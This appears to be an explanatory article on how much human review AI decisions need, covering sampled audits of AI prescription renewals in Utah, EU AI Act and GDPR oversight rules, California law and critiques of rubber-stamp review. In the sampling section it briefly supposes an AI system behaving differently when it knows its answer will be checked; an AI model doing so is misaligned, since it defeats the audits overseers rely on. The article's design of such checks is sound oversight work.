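Replaying old cases through the new model can recover part of the evidence. Suppose the new model gives the same answer as the old one in 480 of the 500 cases, and physicians approve its answers in the other 20. The new model then also has 500 clean cases, after physicians reviewed only 20. This works only if the old cases still resemble new ones and the developer hasn't used them to tune the model. Replay also can't test how the new model would question patients, because the patients' recorded answers are to the old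 model's questions.

Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, warns that once an organisation has accepted an AI system, the vendor may be able to change it significantly with less scrutiny than it first faced. Utah's contract for the acne pilot offers some protection, since all parties must sign any amendment to the company's proposal and safety protocol (Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026)). This prevents an unannounced change of model only if the protocol specifies which model is used.

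### How to sample, and when to go back

A sound sample includes both random and risky cases. Reviewing risky cases reveals more faults per hour, but only random cases can show how often the machine fails where nobody expects it to. The company also has to keep the results from the two groups separate.

Suppose a service issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and flags 50 as risky. Physicians check all 50 and find six faults, then check 100 of the other 950 at random and find one. One fault in 100 suggests about 9.5 among the 950, so the best estimate of the total is 15.5 faults, or about 1.6% of prescriptions. Dividing the seven faults found by the 150 reviews would give 4.7%, about three times too high. The software should pick the random cases after the machine has answered, so that the machine can't behave differently when its answer will be checked.

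The company should decide in advance which results will bring back full checks, because after a bad month it will be tempted to explain the results away. The table shows how often each of two possible rules would trigger full checks with 100 random reviews a month, assuming reviewers catch every fault.

| True error rate | Chance of two or more faults | Chance of three or more faults |
|---|---|---|
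| 0.5% | 9% | 1% |
| 2% | 60% | 32% |
| 5% | 96% | 88% |

If the company considers a fault rate of 0.5% acceptable, a limit of two faults would cause about one false alarm a year. A limit of three would almost never cause one, but the company would take about three months on average to notice that the rate had risen to 2%. It should also restore full checks after one serious injury, a new model or a marked change in the kind of patient, whatever the month's count. Nolla's published targets are conditions for moving to the next stage, but a system that will run for years needs equally definite conditions for moving back.

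Returning to full checks also requires enough reviewers. If each review takes five minutes, the 150 reviews in the example take 12.5 hours a month, while approving all 1,000 prescriptions would take about 83. A company that has kept only enough physicians for the sample can't restore full checks without a backlog, so its rule should slow or stop the machine until enough reviewers are available.

For the same reason, each reviewer needs a limit on cases per hour, and the machine should issue fewer solutions when all reviewers have reached their limit. One of the failures Reid and colleagues expect from systems of AI agents is that oversight saturates faster than people can intervene. Without a limit, a rise in volume could lower the detection rate used in all these calculations, even though nobody decided to lower it.

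### What Utah had to waive

Neither Utah pilot could move beyond full approval without special permission. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the state's licensing division promises not to enforce its rules on unlawful conduct against the AI's renewals, as long as the company follows the agreed protocol. Either the state's AI office or the company can end the agreement at any time.

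A state can't waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the acne pilot raises the questions of whether the system is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission and whether federal law lets software prescribe at all.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include many that help decide on jobs, loans and public benefits, as well as AI in some medical devices and machines. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

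- understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely.

The Act doesn't require a person to approve every output. Oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a company could comply by supervising a system as it runs or, for some uses, by checking a sample of its outputs. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can exempt police, border and asylum authorities from this rule where they consider it disproportionate.

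Awareness of automation bias may not be enough, since even a course on judging AI output critically didn't prevent errors among doctors.

Article 26 also requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in the work.

None of these duties applies yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

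### When a human decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let people ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

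A bank might try to avoid these rules by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that human involvement counts only if it is more than "a token gesture" and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from the agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and lenders made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, applicants would have had little protection, because the lender couldn't explain the score and the agency wouldn't have had to.

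The judgment concerned two separate companies, and the court didn't specify how much independent thought would have been enough. But it did consider what determined the outcome in practice. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

Reviewers who accept 99% of a very accurate machine's recommendations can look like rubber stamps even if they read carefully. An organisation would have a better defence if it could show that its reviewers catch errors planted to test them.

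### A decision that only a clinician may make

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on the grounds that the care isn't medically necessary. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may decide that, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

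The ban on software decisions covers only decisions against the patient, so an insurer can probably let software approve requests at once and send the rest to a clinician. This resembles the rule of checking where errors do the most harm, except that the legislature has already chosen where to check. The insurer can't switch to reviewing only a sample of denials, however accurate its software becomes.

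### Are a few seconds enough?

In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had picked out claims in which the treatment didn't match the diagnosis, and doctors signed off on the denials in batches. Cigna disputed the account. At that speed, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each.

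Such a review would clearly break California's current rule, because nobody can consider a medical history in 1.2 seconds. Ten seconds would hardly be better unless the case depended on a single fact.

Under the GDPR, a reviewer's click after a few seconds would probably count as a token gesture. The decision could still be lawful, but the organisation would have to treat it as fully automated, find one of the permitted grounds and give people the rights that apply to such decisions.

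The answer under Article 14 depends more on the task. The article sets no minimum time, and a few seconds may be enough for an operator who can see that a machine is heading for a person and press a stop button. But it would be hard to argue that someone with five seconds per rejected job application can interpret the output correctly. Companies can make such failures easier to see with SARC, Besanson's design for AI agents, which turns duties like those in Article 14 into checks that run before the agent acts, and records each check. He cautions that this does not certify legal compliance. The record can show that a manager had ten minutes to refuse an order, but not whether the manager read it.

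### Can oversight rules make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that lawmakers rely far too much on human reviewers. He examined 41 policies and found that they expect people to do things that research suggests they mostly can't, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes. He argues that such policies do harm by making faulty or controversial systems seem safe. An agency can justify an algorithm it couldn't otherwise defend by saying that a person will check the results, then blame that person when something goes wrong.

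Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and to provide evidence that its staff can oversee the algorithm as planned. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case and decide whether to approve it.

Utah's renewal pilot illustrates his concern. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. They complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after the state and the company had made it (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). State officials refused, saying the pilot was already safe because a physician was reviewing every refill (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). The pilot may well have been safe, since physicians held back 9% of the recommended renewals.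 But the state measures how often physicians and the AI agree, and physicians who approved everything would agree with it perfectly, so the measure doesn't show how many of the AI's mistakes they catch.

Defenders of human oversight reply that catching errors is only part of its purpose. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list other roles, including taking responsibility and treating people with dignity. Even if a reviewer misses most errors, the person affected by a decision can still question the reviewer, who has the power to reverse it.

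How well a rule secures accountability depends on its details. Doctronic's agreement protects physicians from state discipline if they do nothing more in a renewal than serve as the named prescriber, although patients can still sue the company. The later acne agreement is stricter with the company, which may not use its terms of service to limit its liability for harm caused by the AI's output. That clause might benefit a patient more than a physician's signature would.

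The case for contestability is stronger, because reviewers can find errors more easily when someone complains. Contested decisions are probably wrong more often than ordinary ones, and the person affected can point to the fault and supply facts missing from the machine's input. The reviewer also has far fewer cases to check.

But many people never complain. Suppose a benefits office refuses 10,000 claims and gets 3% of them wrong. If a fifth of the 300 people affected appeal and reviewers correct 80% of those refusals, 48 people get their money and 252 don't. From those 48 successful appeals, the office might conclude that its software was wrong less than 0.5% of the time. If it also reviewed 1,000 refusals at random and caught 70% of the errors, it would find about 21 mistakes and learn that the true rate was at least 2%.
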